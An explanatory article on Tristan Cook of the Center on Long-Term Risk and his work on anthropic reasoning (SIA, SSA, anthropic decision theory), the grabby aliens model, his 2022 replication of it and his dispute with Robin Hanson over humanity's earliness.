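# Tristan Cook on anthropic reasoning, alien civilizations and AI forecasting

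## The anthropic theories and the puzzle of human earliness, up to early 2022

Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions about the world from the fact that one exists as an observer in a particular situation. Humans live 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, on a planet where life arose, and see no sign of other civilizations. Whether these facts make alien civilizations more or less probable depends on how one reasons from them, and philosophers disagree about which rules to use. In April 2022 Tristan Cook, of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), published a model that applies several competing rules to one set of assumptions about life in the universe. These rules lead to opposite conclusions about whether humanity will share its future with aliens.

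The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a charity registered in England that works to reduce s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Cook studied mathematics at Warwick and Cambridge before joining CLR as a summer research fellow in 2021, then became a research analyst and later led its community building. When Jesse Clifton stepped down as Executive Director in January 2025, Cook took over as Managing Director, with Mia Taylor as Interim Research Director (Clifton, *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, 2025). CLR's *Team* page still listed Cook as Managing Director in 2026.

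### Three rules for learning from one's own existence

Each of the traditional theories starts from a prior, the probabilities one would give to possible worlds before taking one's own existence into account, and then adjusts it. The theories count observer-moments, which are brief time-segments of an observer. Cook put the adjustments into a common notation in *Anthropics*, a set of notes from February 2023. For each possible world Wᵢ, let Yᵢ be the set of observer-moments exactly like one's current one. Let Rᵢ be the reference class in that world, the set of observers among whom one treats oneself as a random member. Vertical bars count the members of a set, so |Yᵢ| is the number of one's exact copies in world i. The evidence E is that one is having this particular observer-moment, and the theories differ only in the likelihood P(E | Wᵢ) by which they multiply the prior.

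Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), one reasons as if one were a random draw from all *possible* observer-moments, across every world in the prior:

P(E | Wᵢ) = |Yᵢ| / (|R₁| + |R₂| + … + |Rₘ|)

The denominator is the same for every world, so it cancels, leaving |Yᵢ|. A world with twice as many copies of oneself gets twice the boost. The choice of reference class makes no difference, provided that it includes all the copies.

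The self-sampling assumption (SSA) restricts the draw to observer-moments that *actually exist* in whichever world is the real one:

P(E | Wᵢ) = |Yᵢ| / |Rᵢ|

The denominator now varies from world to world, so it no longer cancels. This favors worlds where observers in one's own situation make up a larger share of the reference class. The person reasoning chooses the class, which could be all observers, all humans, or all humans outside computer simulations.

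The smallest possible reference class contains only one's exact copies. Using it gives minimal reference class SSA, in which the likelihood is |Yᵢ| / |Yᵢ| = 1 for any world with at least one copy and 0 for any world with none. Updating therefore rules out the worlds without copies and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

A small example shows how the three differ. World A has a single civilization, ours. World B has 1,000 civilizations of equal size, ten of which have exactly our history and observations. The prior is 50:50.

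| Rule | Relative likelihood of A | Relative likelihood of B | Resulting probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 1 | 10 | 10/11, about 91% |
| SSA, all civilizations in the class | 1/1 | 10/1,000 | 0.01/1.01, about 1% |
| Minimal reference class SSA | 1 | 1 | 50% |

SIA and broad SSA each have a notorious consequence. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose definitions Cook adapts, imagined a "presumptuous philosopher" comparing two cosmologies that are equally good as physics, one with vastly more observers than the other. If the larger one also has proportionally more people in the philosopher's own position, SIA makes the philosopher all but certain that it is true before physicists have run the experiment that would decide the matter. SSA leads to the Doomsday argument. People alive now are unusually early if humanity has trillions of people still to come, but ordinary if it dies out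 soon, so SSA with all humans in the reference class shifts probability towards an early end. Minimal reference class SSA avoids both consequences, but it allows one to infer hardly anything from one's own existence.

### Deciding without anthropic probabilities

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, proposed to stop adjusting the prior at all. His paper *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) works mainly with the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, with a drug in between that erases her memory of the first waking. When she wakes, the probability she should assign to tails is one half under SSA, with her wakings as the reference class, and two thirds under SIA. Keeping score over many repetitions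 doesn't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether to count correct guesses per waking or per coin toss.

So Armstrong asks what Beauty should pay, at each waking, for a coupon worth £1 if the coin fell tails. Her wakings are indistinguishable, so she makes the same decision at each. If she adds up the gains of all her wakings, the expected value of buying at £x is ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x, or 1 − 3x/2, and she should buy at any price below £2/3. If she cares about the average gain per waking, the expected value is ½(1 − x) − ½x, or ½ − x, and her limit is £1/2. These are the prices that an SIA believer and an SSA believer, respectively, would intuitively pay, but Beauty arrives at them while giving heads and tails equal probability throughout.

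Anthropic decision theory (ADT) extends this to agents who are not exact copies. Armstrong defines a *linking* as any restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if both agents, believing it, decide in a way that makes it true. For identical agents, "we will choose alike" is self-confirming, but "we will choose differently" is not, because two copies who both believe it still choose alike. An ADT agent accepts a self-confirming linking with any other agent who would do the same, then maximises expected utility using the unadjusted prior. Agents who are merely similar may dispute who gets more of the gains, and Armstrong assumes an agreed way of dividing them but does not specify one.

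Suppose that in both world A and world B, our civilization can adopt a policy that raises the welfare of each of its members by one unit. Any civilization in exactly our situation will adopt it if we do, so one civilization benefits in A and ten benefit in B. Someone who values total welfare therefore gives B ten times the weight of A. Someone who values average welfare gives A 100 times the weight of B, because the average rises by a full unit in A, where everyone gains, but by only 0.01 in B, where ten civilizations in a thousand gain.

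The difference can reverse a choice. A policy might give each member of the civilization one unit if B is real and take five units from each if A is. On the total view, a gain of one unit across ten civilizations outweighs a loss of five in a single civilization, so the policy is worth adopting. On the average view, the possible gain is 0.01 and the possible loss is 5, so the policy is a terrible idea. Both people put the probability of B at exactly 50%. The ratios 10:1 and 1:100 are the likelihood ratios of SIA and broad SSA, so the ethical theory now plays the role that the anthropic theory played before.

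Someone who averages welfare only over exact copies weights A and B equally, as under minimal reference class SSA. Armstrong points out that SSA's awkward dependence on the reference class closely resembles an old difficulty with average utilitarianism, whose conclusions change with the population being averaged over. This mostly moves the arbitrariness into the choice of whom to care about, which is at least a recognisable question. Selfish agents behave as under SIA or SSA depending on whether physical or psychological continuity determines what counts as "me".

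Armstrong applies the same approach to the presumptuous philosopher and the Doomsday argument. A philosopher who values total welfare may accept extreme odds on the larger cosmology, because a huge number of copies would make the same bet there and all would win. A selfish one bets at even odds. In the Doomsday case, an average utilitarian choosing between a prize that depends on humanity's survival and an equally likely prize that depends on something unrelated will prefer the second, because survival brings more people and the prize then raises average welfare less. This preference looks like a belief that humanity will end soon, but it comes entirely from the averaging.

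### Hard steps and the early arrival of humanity

These rules matter when one asks when intelligent life should appear. In 1983 Brandon Carter modelled the development of a civilization from nonliving matter as a series of steps, some of them "hard", meaning that their expected completion time is much longer than the time a planet stays habitable. If a hard step has expected time *a* and the planet is habitable for time *T*, the chance of completing the step in time is roughly *T*/*a*. A second hard step can begin only after the first is complete, so the chance of completing both in time is about *T*²/(2*a*₁*a*₂). For *n* hard steps, it is about *Tⁿ*/(*n*! *a*₁*a*₂…*a*ₙ). Harder steps make the chance smaller, but it still grows as the *n*th power of *T*. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce a civilization, and one that stays habitable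 ten times as long is a million times as likely.

The number of hard steps has to be guessed from the history of one planet. On the rare planets where every hard step succeeds, the steps and the time left over at the end each take up, on average, an equal share of the habitable window, however difficult the individual steps were. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, put Earth's window at about 5.4 billion years. About 1.1 billion years remain before the planet becomes uninhabitable for complex life, which would fit about four hard steps. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which would fit about twelve. After further corrections, they use six in their model as a cautious middle value and treat anything from three to twelve as plausible.

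The power law makes humanity look early. Small, dim stars burn far longer than the Sun, the smallest for about 20,000 billion years. If their planets can bear advanced life, the *Tⁿ* rule implies that nearly all civilizations arise on such planets, over a future many times longer than the universe's current age. Hanson, an economist, and his co-authors combine the rule with estimates of star formation and stellar lifetimes and find that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today. The share can be lower only if there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

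The second condition concerns L_max, which in Cook's model is the longest time that any planet stays habitable. Astronomers have reasons to think it could be short. Planets close enough to a dim star to be warm may keep one face permanently towards it, suffer its flares and lose their atmospheres early. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes advanced life develops much as it did on Earth, and that ocean worlds, a large fraction of all planets, would escape most of these problems. Nobody has observed life on either kind of planet, so estimates of L_max still depend on judgement.

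### Grabby civilizations as a deadline

Hanson and colleagues explain humanity's earliness by proposing a deadline for civilizations to appear. They suppose that some civilizations become "grabby", meaning that they expand at a sizeable fraction of light speed, visibly change the space they hold and prevent new civilizations from arising there. Grabby civilizations would fill the universe soon, by cosmic standards, so the huge number of late civilizations that the power law predicts would never arise. Among the civilizations that do arise, one that appears after 13.8 billion years is not unusual.

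Their model has three parameters. They estimate the power *n* from the history of Earth. To estimate the rate at which grabby civilizations arise, they treat humanity's date as a random draw from the dates at which such civilizations begin, equally likely to fall at any percentile. They argue that this is justified even if humanity never expands, because the date at which it could have expanded is still informative. They infer the expansion speed from the empty sky. Slow expanders would be visible as large altered patches, whereas fast ones arrive soon after their light does, so few observers ever see them coming. From these inputs they estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the volume of the universe, and that humanity's descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

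In 2019, Lukas Finnveden had argued for a crowded universe without appealing to human earliness, using only SIA and the fact that we see no other civilizations. The observable universe has about 10²² stars. If one star in 10¹⁰ gave rise to a civilization, there would be 10¹² civilizations, and at least one would almost certainly have reached the Milky Way already. Rates of one in 10²⁰ and one in 10³⁰ are both compatible with what we see. In a sufficiently large universe, the first rate yields 10¹⁰ times as many copies of us as the second, so SIA multiplies its probability by that factor. Finnveden obtained the same factor, as a weight on decisions, from theories like ADT combined with a concern for total welfare. Civilizations should then be about as common as our observations allow. Under SIA, other civilizations would on average have already colonised 95% of the reachable universe by the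 time ships from Earth got there.

S. Jay Olson and Toby Ord, also working with SIA, found in 2021 that it lowers one's estimate of the fraction of civilizations that ever expand. SIA favours worlds with many civilizations in our position, and more of these can exist if fewer civilizations expand and fill the space available. Someone who accepts SIA should therefore expect many alien civilizations but give humanity a lower chance of expanding.

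Hanson and colleagues do not say which anthropic theory their argument relies on. In an online discussion while he was still replicating their model, Cook read them as tacitly using SSA, with observers in all civilizations that are not yet grabby as the reference class. The likelihood is then the number of such observers who see what we see (a universe of this age, a planet about 4.5 billion years into its habitable life, no aliens) divided by the number of all such observers. If long-lived planets are habitable and there are no grabby civilizations, late arrivals increase the denominator and make our observations highly atypical. Enough grabby civilizations would prevent those late arrivals, though too many would have prevented us as well. Cook compared the argument to the Doomsday argument, since in both a shortened future makes the present typical.

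Another participant asked why, if we can take some observations for granted, we should not do the same with the age of the universe and discard the whole analysis. Cook had meant to keep the reference class fixed and use the observation only in the numerator, but he granted that one could also narrow the class to observers who see a universe of this age. We might still look odd for living on a short-lived planet, but one could narrow the class again to deal with that. Narrowing it as far as possible gives minimal reference class SSA, under which no civilization can be early for its class. Under SIA the denominator cancels, so the number of later civilizations does not matter. Of these rules, only SSA with a broad reference class implies that humanity's earliness needs a deadline to explain it.

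## Cook's 2022 model: one prior, opposite conclusions about aliens

Cook quantified this disagreement in April 2022, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. Cook describes each possible universe by eight unknown quantities, gives each quantity a prior, and calculates how many civilizations in humanity's situation would arise for each set of values. Cook then reweights those sets under each theory.

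### Eight unknown quantities

Cook calls a civilization intelligent if it is at least as technologically advanced as ours. The first four quantities below concern how such civilizations develop, the next two concern habitability, and the last two concern expansion.

| Quantity | Meaning | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of hard steps | Up to 20, with smaller numbers more probable |
| h | Typical expected time for a hard step (geometric mean) | Each step between 1 and 10²⁰ billion years, all orders of magnitude equally likely |
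| d | Combined length of the easier steps | 0.1 to 4.5 billion years, median 0.7 |
| w | Chance of passing every "try-once" step | Median about 4% |
| L_max | Longest time any planet stays habitable | Above 5 and up to 20,000 billion years, median about 8 |
| u | Habitability of the early universe relative to today's | 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.99, all orders of magnitude equally likely |
| f_GC | Fraction of intelligent civilizations that become grabby | 1% to 100%, median about 50% |
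| v | Speed of expansion | At least 1% of light speed, median 50% |

A planet gets only one chance at a try-once step, such as forming with the right initial conditions. If only one planet in 10³⁰ passes, that alone would explain why we see no aliens, even if none of the later steps were hard.

The prior on n has three versions. The "bullish" one favours few hard steps and so predicts many civilizations, the "bearish" one allows for more steps, and the "balanced" one lies between them. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) recounts that Carter began with only one or two hard steps. Cook does not use the time Earth has left to estimate n, because that inference already relies on an anthropic theory. This also means that revised estimates of that time do not change his prior. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*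 (2024) points out that a longer-lived biosphere would imply proportionally fewer hard steps.

Cook tuned the balanced prior to resemble earlier estimates of how common civilizations are. Its median is about one civilization per volume the size of the observable universe, before accounting for civilizations that prevent others from arising.

### From planets to civilizations like ours

The arrival rate α(t) is the number of intelligent civilizations that would appear per unit of time, in a volume the size of the observable universe, if none got in another's way:

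α(t) = w · γᵤ(t) · T(L_max) · ∫ f(t − b) · ρ(b) · [1 − H(t − b)] db

Inside the integral, b is the date when a star and its planets form, and ρ(b) is the rate of star formation at that date. The function f is the probability density for completing all the steps after a time t − b, and the bracketed term is the fraction of planets still habitable at that age. Outside the integral, T is the number of candidate planets, γᵤ(t) is the fraction of them that can host advanced life at time t, and w is the chance of passing the try-once steps.

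T grows as the square root of L_max, from about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ planets when L_max is 10 billion years to 7 × 10²⁰ when it is 20,000 billion. Cook chose T and H so that the number of planets with a habitable span like Earth's is the same whatever L_max is. A larger L_max therefore adds only long-lived planets, which matters a great deal under SSA.

Next comes expansion. A grabby civilization born at time b fills a sphere of volume V(b,t) by time t, after allowing for the stretching of space. The fraction of the universe still unoccupied is

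g(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ f_GC · α(b) · V(b,t) db)

The integral is the expected number of grabby civilizations whose spheres cover a given point. If civilizations start at random places, the chance that no sphere covers the point is e to the power of minus that number. This chance is 37% when the expected number is one, 5% when it is three, and 0.005% when it is ten. So a modest change in the difficulty of the steps can take the universe from almost empty to full.

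The astronomer David Kipping derives the same kind of formula without hard steps in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026). In his model, waves of expansion can start in any galaxy, at a constant rate, from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. Half the universe would be full today if one galaxy in a million had launched a wave at a tenth of light speed, or if one in a billion had launched a wave at close to light speed. The filling would therefore be abrupt even if the hard-steps theory, which critics have challenged, were wrong.

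Cook can now count the civilizations in our situation, meaning those that arrive today on a planet with 4.5 billion habitable years behind it and about one billion ahead:

#N_XIC ∝ w · γᵤ(now) · f(4.5 billion years) · g(now)

The # sign marks a count that allows for civilizations that grabby ones have prevented. Cook runs every calculation with two versions of the evidence. The stronger version is that we see no grabby civilization, which means no light from one has reached us, so g(now) must use spheres that grow at light speed. The weaker version is that we are not inside a grabby civilization, so the spheres grow at speed v. The stronger version rules out more worlds because light travels faster than the colonists. Cook leans towards it, citing an infrared survey of about 100,000 galaxies that found none with a civilization using more than 85% of the starlight. That version would be wrong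 if grabby civilizations hide or are hard to detect.

As life becomes easier to start, #N_XIC first rises and then falls toward zero. Cook calls the peak a "sweet spot", just short of the point where grabby civilizations have crowded out everyone at our date. Kipping works out a simple case in which observers like us and expanding civilizations both become more common in proportion to a rate λ. The number of observers like us then varies as λ·exp(−kλ), which is largest when 63% of the universe is full. Cook's w enters his equations in the same way. In some worlds beyond the peak, light from grabby civilizations has already reached everywhere. These worlds make up 44% of the bullish prior, 26% of the balanced and 16% of the bearish, and they are ruled out under every theory.

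### What each theory does with the count

| Rule | Weight that multiplies the prior |
|---|---|
| SIA | #N_XIC |
| SSA, civilizations before expansion | #N_XIC / #N_IC |
| SSA, all observers | #N_XIC / [1 − g] |
| ADT, total utilitarian | f_GC · #N_XIC · #V |
| ADT, average utilitarian | f_GC · #N_XIC · #V / [1 − g] |

Here #N_IC is the number of intelligent civilizations that ever arise, and #V is the volume that a grabby civilization from Earth would get, given its neighbours. In this table g is the fraction left unoccupied once all expansion ends, so 1 − g is the share that grabby civilizations eventually hold.

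SIA gives more weight to worlds with more observers in our position, so nearly empty worlds lose almost all their probability. It favours worlds near the density of civilizations that produces the most such observers. At that density, other civilizations will later fill much of the space around us.

Under SSA with pre-expansion civilizations as the reference class, having more civilizations does not in itself raise a world's likelihood. In a sparse universe, w multiplies both #N_XIC and #N_IC and cancels, so a world with one civilization in a billion observable universes has the same likelihood as a world with one in ten. Late arrivals on long-lived planets still lower a world's likelihood, but a small L_max prevents them just as a grabby deadline does. Cook's prior already favours a small L_max, so most of the probability goes there, leaving little need for a deadline to explain the lack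 of late arrivals.

If the reference class includes all observers, the denominator grows with the space that grabby civilizations end up holding, because Cook assumes they create far more observers than civilizations that stay at home. More civilizations like ours then mean proportionally more observers unlike us. This reference class also favors the lowest expansion speed v that the prior allows, because slower expansion produces fewer observers unlike us. Cook does not consider the result very informative, since he expects grabby civilizations to simulate observers like us, who would belong in the numerator.

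The ADT weights measure decision-worthiness, or how much a world should count in one's choices. Cook counts only copies of us whose civilization later becomes grabby, because such a civilization controls vastly more resources than one that stays at home. He also assumes that present decisions can influence what that civilization does, for instance through values locked into an advanced AI, and that this influence is proportional to the volume the civilization controls. For a total utilitarian, more copies mean more influence, but more neighbours leave each copy's civilization less space. The weights therefore favour a moderately populated universe, with around 40 grabby civilizations in a volume the size of the region we could ever affect.

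An average utilitarian cares about the *share* of all grabby resources that our copies' civilizations control. Adding civilizations everywhere raises the copies' holdings and the total together, so worlds with more civilizations again get no extra weight, and the weights are close to those of SSA.

### The results

These are the resulting credences, or betting weights for ADT, that humanity is alone in the observable universe, given that we see no grabby civilization:

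| Rule | Bullish prior | Balanced prior | Bearish prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| ADT, total utilitarian | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| SSA, civilizations before expansion | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| ADT, average utilitarian | 70% | 89% | 94% |

The choice of theory affects the answer far more than the prior does. Under SSA with pre-expansion civilizations, moving from the bullish to the bearish prior shifts the answer by 28 percentage points. Replacing SSA with SIA on the balanced prior lowers it from 85% to almost zero.

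The ADT rows show how much weight each possibility should get in decisions, rather than how likely it is. The unadjusted balanced prior gives about even odds that an observable universe contains less than one civilization on average. The 0.2% means that a total utilitarian should act almost entirely as if other civilizations exist, because most of what their decisions can achieve lies in those worlds. An average utilitarian with the same beliefs should mostly act as if we are alone.

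### How much depends on long-lived planets

The SSA and average utilitarian figures depend on L_max, and Cook tested this by changing its prior. One variant centres the prior on 500 billion years and leaves only a 0.3% chance that L_max is below 10 billion. SSA with pre-expansion civilizations still gives a 58% probability that we are alone, because it raises the probability that L_max is below 10 billion years from 0.3% to 55%. This multiplies the odds by about 400, which is a large update to make without observing any planets around dim stars.

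Ruling out short L_max altogether removes this escape. Cook told a reader that SSA gives about a 30% chance that we are alone if one is certain that some planets stay habitable for at least 20 billion years, and about 10% if the minimum is 50 billion. With a different set of priors, flat or log-uniform on all eight quantities and L_max at least 30 billion years, the chance is 59% if we see no grabby civilization and 40% if we are only not inside one. These numbers are probably higher because the flat priors allow life to be extraordinarily rare, with w as low as 10⁻³⁰. The higher numbers also complicate the report's summary, which states that certainty about long-lived habitable planets should make an SSA believer expect grabby civilizations in our future light cone. Whether it should depends on the other priors and on how one interprets the empty sky.

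The results under SIA and under ADT with total utilitarianism barely change in any of these tests. SIA also favours a small L_max, since long-lived planets can only add rivals that might have prevented us from existing, but the high probability it gives to other civilizations does not depend on L_max being small.

More recent work supports a milder version of SSA's inference about dim stars. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) treat a person's full set of memories as the evidence and the person as a random draw from the observers who exist. The likelihood is then the fraction of observers who live around stars like the Sun. This counts against worlds where red dwarfs host the large majority of life, but they conclude that red dwarfs and Sun-like stars could still host comparable amounts of life, and that life around red dwarfs could lie mostly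 in the future. Their argument uses the same kind of sampling as SSA, so it gives someone who rejects SSA no independent reason to think L_max is small. Observations of planets around red dwarfs could provide such a reason, and Cook thinks this information would be very valuable to anyone who reasons by SSA or as an average utilitarian.

The model also assumes that long-lived planets differ from others only in how long they stay habitable. One reader objected that smaller stars may support less life at any moment, which would offset some of the extra time. Cook agreed, and expected the correction to weaken the SSA case for aliens further, because we would look less early.

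Other inputs are rough. Cook said he had chosen the prior for w "pretty arbitrarily" and the prior for u mostly arbitrarily, and that he would now let the universe become habitable sooner. He set the 1% floor on f_GC mainly to keep the random sampling reliable. He defends the priors by arguing that flat and log-uniform priors over wide ranges lead to roughly the same conclusions. This makes their exact shapes less worrying, but the ranges still depend on judgement.

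### Simulated observers

Grabby civilizations might run simulations containing observers like us, and even a small effort would produce an enormous number of these observers. Cook uses Bostrom's estimate that the resources of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around the Milky Way, could sustain 10²⁹ human lives per second. Fewer than 10¹² humans will probably have lived before any expansion begins, so 10⁻¹⁷ of those resources, used for one second, would be enough to simulate as many lives.

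Cook considers civilizations that simulate either their own past or a representative sample of others, with a budget that is either fixed or proportional to their resources. Some combinations reproduce weights from the table above. If civilizations simulate their own past in proportion to their resources, SIA's weight becomes f_GC · #N_XIC · #V, the same as the total utilitarian's under ADT, because bigger civilizations now contain more copies of us. SSA over all observers becomes identical to the average utilitarian case. If civilizations instead simulate a representative sample in proportion to their resources, SSA over all observers gives the same results as SSA over pre-expansion civilizations. The latter never changes because its reference class excludes anyone inside a grabby civilization.

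The theories still disagree in every variant about whether we are alone. SIA gives this a probability of at most 0.2%, while SSA over all observers gives it between 85% and 89% on the balanced prior. The estimated fraction of civilizations that expand, f_GC, changes more. Without simulations, SIA favours a low f_GC, as Olson and Ord had found, but this effect weakens or disappears once expanding civilizations also create observers like us.

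### Two example worlds and the chance of contact

The Center on Long-Term Risk report opens with two example worlds to illustrate the weights. One has the highest likelihood, among a million random draws, under both SIA and SSA with pre-expansion civilizations. The other is the kind of world a total utilitarian using ADT would bet on.

| | Highest likelihood | High decision-worthiness |
|---|---|---|
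| Hard steps | 5, averaging 75 billion years | 8, averaging 23 billion years |
| Civilizations that become grabby | 2.5% | 90% |
| Grabby civilizations per observable universe | 7,000 | 150 |
| Expansion speed (fraction of light speed) | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Share of our future light cone that a civilization from Earth would hold | 0.1% | 31% |
| Median wait until one is visible from Earth | 1.5 billion years | 20 billion years |

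Red dwarf planets are uninhabitable in both worlds. The first world is full of civilizations that mostly don't expand, so many can exist in our position, and grabby civilizations already hold 22% of the universe. In the second world, civilizations are scarce, and nearly every one like ours expands into a large territory. A total utilitarian accepts having fewer copies in the second world because those copies control far more.

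The same world has the highest likelihood under SSA and SIA, but SSA still implies that we are probably alone. Likelihood measures how well a world fits the evidence, and the final credence also depends on the prior probability of all the worlds that fit. Under SSA, many nearly empty worlds with a small L_max fit tolerably well, and together they outweigh the crowded ones.

Even in worlds where grabby civilizations are common, we are unlikely to encounter one soon. In the highest-likelihood world, the chance that light from a grabby civilization first reaches Earth in the next hundred years is about one in 20 million. When a reader asked for the highest reasonable chance of an encounter within 1,000 years, Cook combined SIA, the bullish prior and the assumption that grabby civilizations hide, and got a median chance of about 2.5 in a million that one would arrive here. These figures cover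 only civilizations whose light or ships have yet to arrive. Cook thinks we are more likely to discover, with better telescopes, a grabby civilization whose light is already reaching us.

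## The dispute with Robin Hanson and Cook's case for reasoning from decisions, 2022 to 2023

Cook's SSA results contradicted Hanson and colleagues, who had argued that a deadline set by grabby civilizations explains humanity's early date. The two models use different priors, but Cook also thought the earlier argument contained a mistake. In an appendix to the Center on Long-Term Risk report, he argued that Hanson and colleagues use one reference class to estimate the number of hard steps, *n*, and another to conclude that humanity is early.

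### Two reference classes in one argument

The estimate of *n* starts from timing. Earth has been habitable for about 4.5 billion years and has about one billion left. If we compare humanity only with observers on planets with the same habitable span, the likelihood of our date is proportional to *n* × (4.5/5.5)*ⁿ*, which is 0.8 for one hard step, 1.6 for three, 1.8 for five and 1.6 for eight. SSA with this reference class therefore favours roughly three to eight steps, and Cook accepts that inference when it is considered alone.

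The claim that we are early compares humanity with civilizations on all planets, including any around long-lived stars. Using the same comparison class to estimate *n* gives a very different answer. Cook imagines a universe with no grabby civilizations and equal numbers of two kinds of planet, habitable for about 5 billion and 100 billion years. A long-lived planet is about 20 times as likely as one like Earth to produce a civilization if there is one hard step, and 8,000 times as likely if there are three. With three steps, almost every civilization therefore lives on a planet unlike ours, and finding ourselves here after 4.5 billion years is about 150 times less likely than with one step.

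Splitting the broad-class likelihood in two shows where the answers diverge:

P(Earth-like planet and our date | *n*) = P(Earth-like planet | *n*) × P(our date | Earth-like planet, *n*)

The second factor favours three to eight steps. The first falls steeply as *n* grows, if long-lived planets are habitable. Anyone who estimates *n* from the second factor alone, and then ranks humanity among all civilizations, has left out the first factor's evidence against a large *n*.

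Cook concluded that only some combinations are consistent. Someone who keeps the narrow class throughout can accept many hard steps and any L_max, the longest time any planet stays habitable. But humanity is then not especially early, because star formation is winding down and all life on planets like Earth will appear within about 50 billion years. Someone who keeps the broad class can pair few steps with a large L_max, or many steps with a small one. Humanity looks early in the broad class only with both many steps and a large L_max, which Cook called incompatible.

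### Hanson's reply

In *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* (July 2022), Hanson accepted the arithmetic of the two-planet example but denied that it refuted anything. The 2021 paper's claim was that humanity looks early unless *n* or L_max is low. An example with long-lived planets and no deadline is bound to favour a low *n*, so Hanson thought Cook had merely restated that claim.

Cook's full model does include a deadline, and it still pushes L_max down. Hanson blamed the priors. The three priors on *n* have medians of 0, 1 and 3. Hanson read the prior on L_max as having a median of about 10 billion years, although he put the median lifetime of actual planets at 5,000 billion. He argued that a model that gives so little probability to large values cannot show whether they are compatible. Even under Cook's wider prior, centred on 500 billion years, the update lowered the median of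 L_max to 7 billion. But 60% of the resulting probability lay on worlds with less than one grabby civilization per observable universe, far too few to create a deadline.

Hanson then separated two reasons why our date favours a small L_max. The first is that a larger L_max means more planets, so ours makes up a smaller share of them. This changes the likelihood by a factor of ten for every hundredfold change in L_max. The second is the power law. Without a deadline, a planet that lasts 4,000 times as long is 4,000 times as likely to produce a civilization if there is one hard step, and 16 million times as likely if there are two (Hanson's post has eight million). He argued that a grabby deadline cancels this second, much stronger effect, and so offers another explanation of our date.

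He also worried that Cook's formula for the space that civilizations occupy treats their locations as independent, even though civilizations block one another. He doubted that this made much difference.

### What Cook conceded and what he maintained

Cook replied in the comments under his own report. He agreed that evidence other than the time Earth has left, such as the apparent difficulty of particular steps in evolution, gives reason to expect more than three hard steps. He wrote that his prior on *n* had been naive for leaving this evidence out. But he maintained that it is an error to estimate *n* from the time remaining and then also reason from our typicality among all civilizations.

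To assess compatibility, he compared the likelihoods of pairs of values for *n* and L_max. These likelihoods do not depend on the prior for either variable. He began with a simplified model in which the universe becomes habitable 5 billion years after the Big Bang and every civilization becomes grabby. In this model, no more civilizations can arise if there are at least 5,000 at 20 billion years, and we would not exist if there were already 1,000 at 10 billion years.

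A deadline at 20 billion years gives a long-lived planet up to 15 billion years to complete the steps, three times as long as a planet like Earth has. With six steps, the long-lived planet is then 3⁶, or 729, times as likely to succeed as the Earth-like one. A deadline within the next billion years would reduce that advantage to a factor of about 2⁶, or 64. With no deadline, a planet habitable for 100 billion years would be 64 million times as likely to succeed as one habitable for 5 billion. So a deadline cancels most of the power-law effect, as Hanson said, but the remainder still counts against a large L_max, and the count effect adds to it.

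The full model gives the same result. With five hard steps averaging 10,000 billion years each and every civilization expanding at the speed of light, the likelihood is about 3 × 10⁻²² if L_max is 5 billion years and 1.5 × 10⁻²⁵ if it is 10,000 billion. The deadline makes the second figure high compared with other worlds that have such a large L_max, but it is still 2,000 times lower than the first. The count effect accounts for a factor of about 45, and the extra time on long-lived planets for roughly another 45. Cook added that a deadline appears in only a very small part of the range of possible worlds.

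Hanson was right about the prior on *n*. Cook's objection to mixing reference classes is also sound, and Hanson does not answer it in his post, though it matters less if biology gives independent grounds for a large *n*. "Incompatible" was too strong, because many hard steps and a large L_max can go together, although the combination lowers the likelihood by a factor of about 2,000 in Cook's example. Someone whose prior odds in favour of long-lived habitable planets were above about 2,000 to 1 could still reasonably favour a deadline. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much prior probability a small L_max deserves.

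### Why not take the age of the universe for granted?

The dispute assumes SSA with a broad reference class. While Cook was still building the model, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes had asked why we should not simply take the universe's age for granted. Earlier in the same exchange, which appears in *All of Tristan Cook's Comments + Replies*, Byrnes noted that SSA counts observers rather than civilizations, so a civilization with ten times as many citizens should get ten times the weight. Cook agreed, and suggested also conditioning on an observation such as how long ago computers were invented, so that a civilization's total population would not matter.

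Byrnes's question about the universe's age was a reply to this suggestion. Cook answered that Hanson and colleagues already use that age to convert their model's time units into years. He also granted that one could narrow the reference class to observers who see a universe of this age.

Cook's suggestion about computers arguably also requires a narrower reference class. If the condition applies only to the numerator of the SSA ratio, as he intended, the denominator includes every citizen of every long-lived civilization, so population still matters. But if the class can be narrowed to observers at a certain stage of technology, nothing in SSA rules out narrowing it to observers at a certain cosmic date, and then humanity's early arrival needs no explanation.

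### Choosing policies instead of probabilities

Cook's preferred approach uses no reference class. In February 2023, in *Tristan Cook's Quick takes*, a thread of short posts he had opened in 2021, he proposed treating anthropic puzzles purely as decision problems, as Armstrong's ADT does, with no anthropic probabilities to update. He regards SIA and SSA as valid interpretations of what we might want "probability" to mean, but not as the way to approach these problems.

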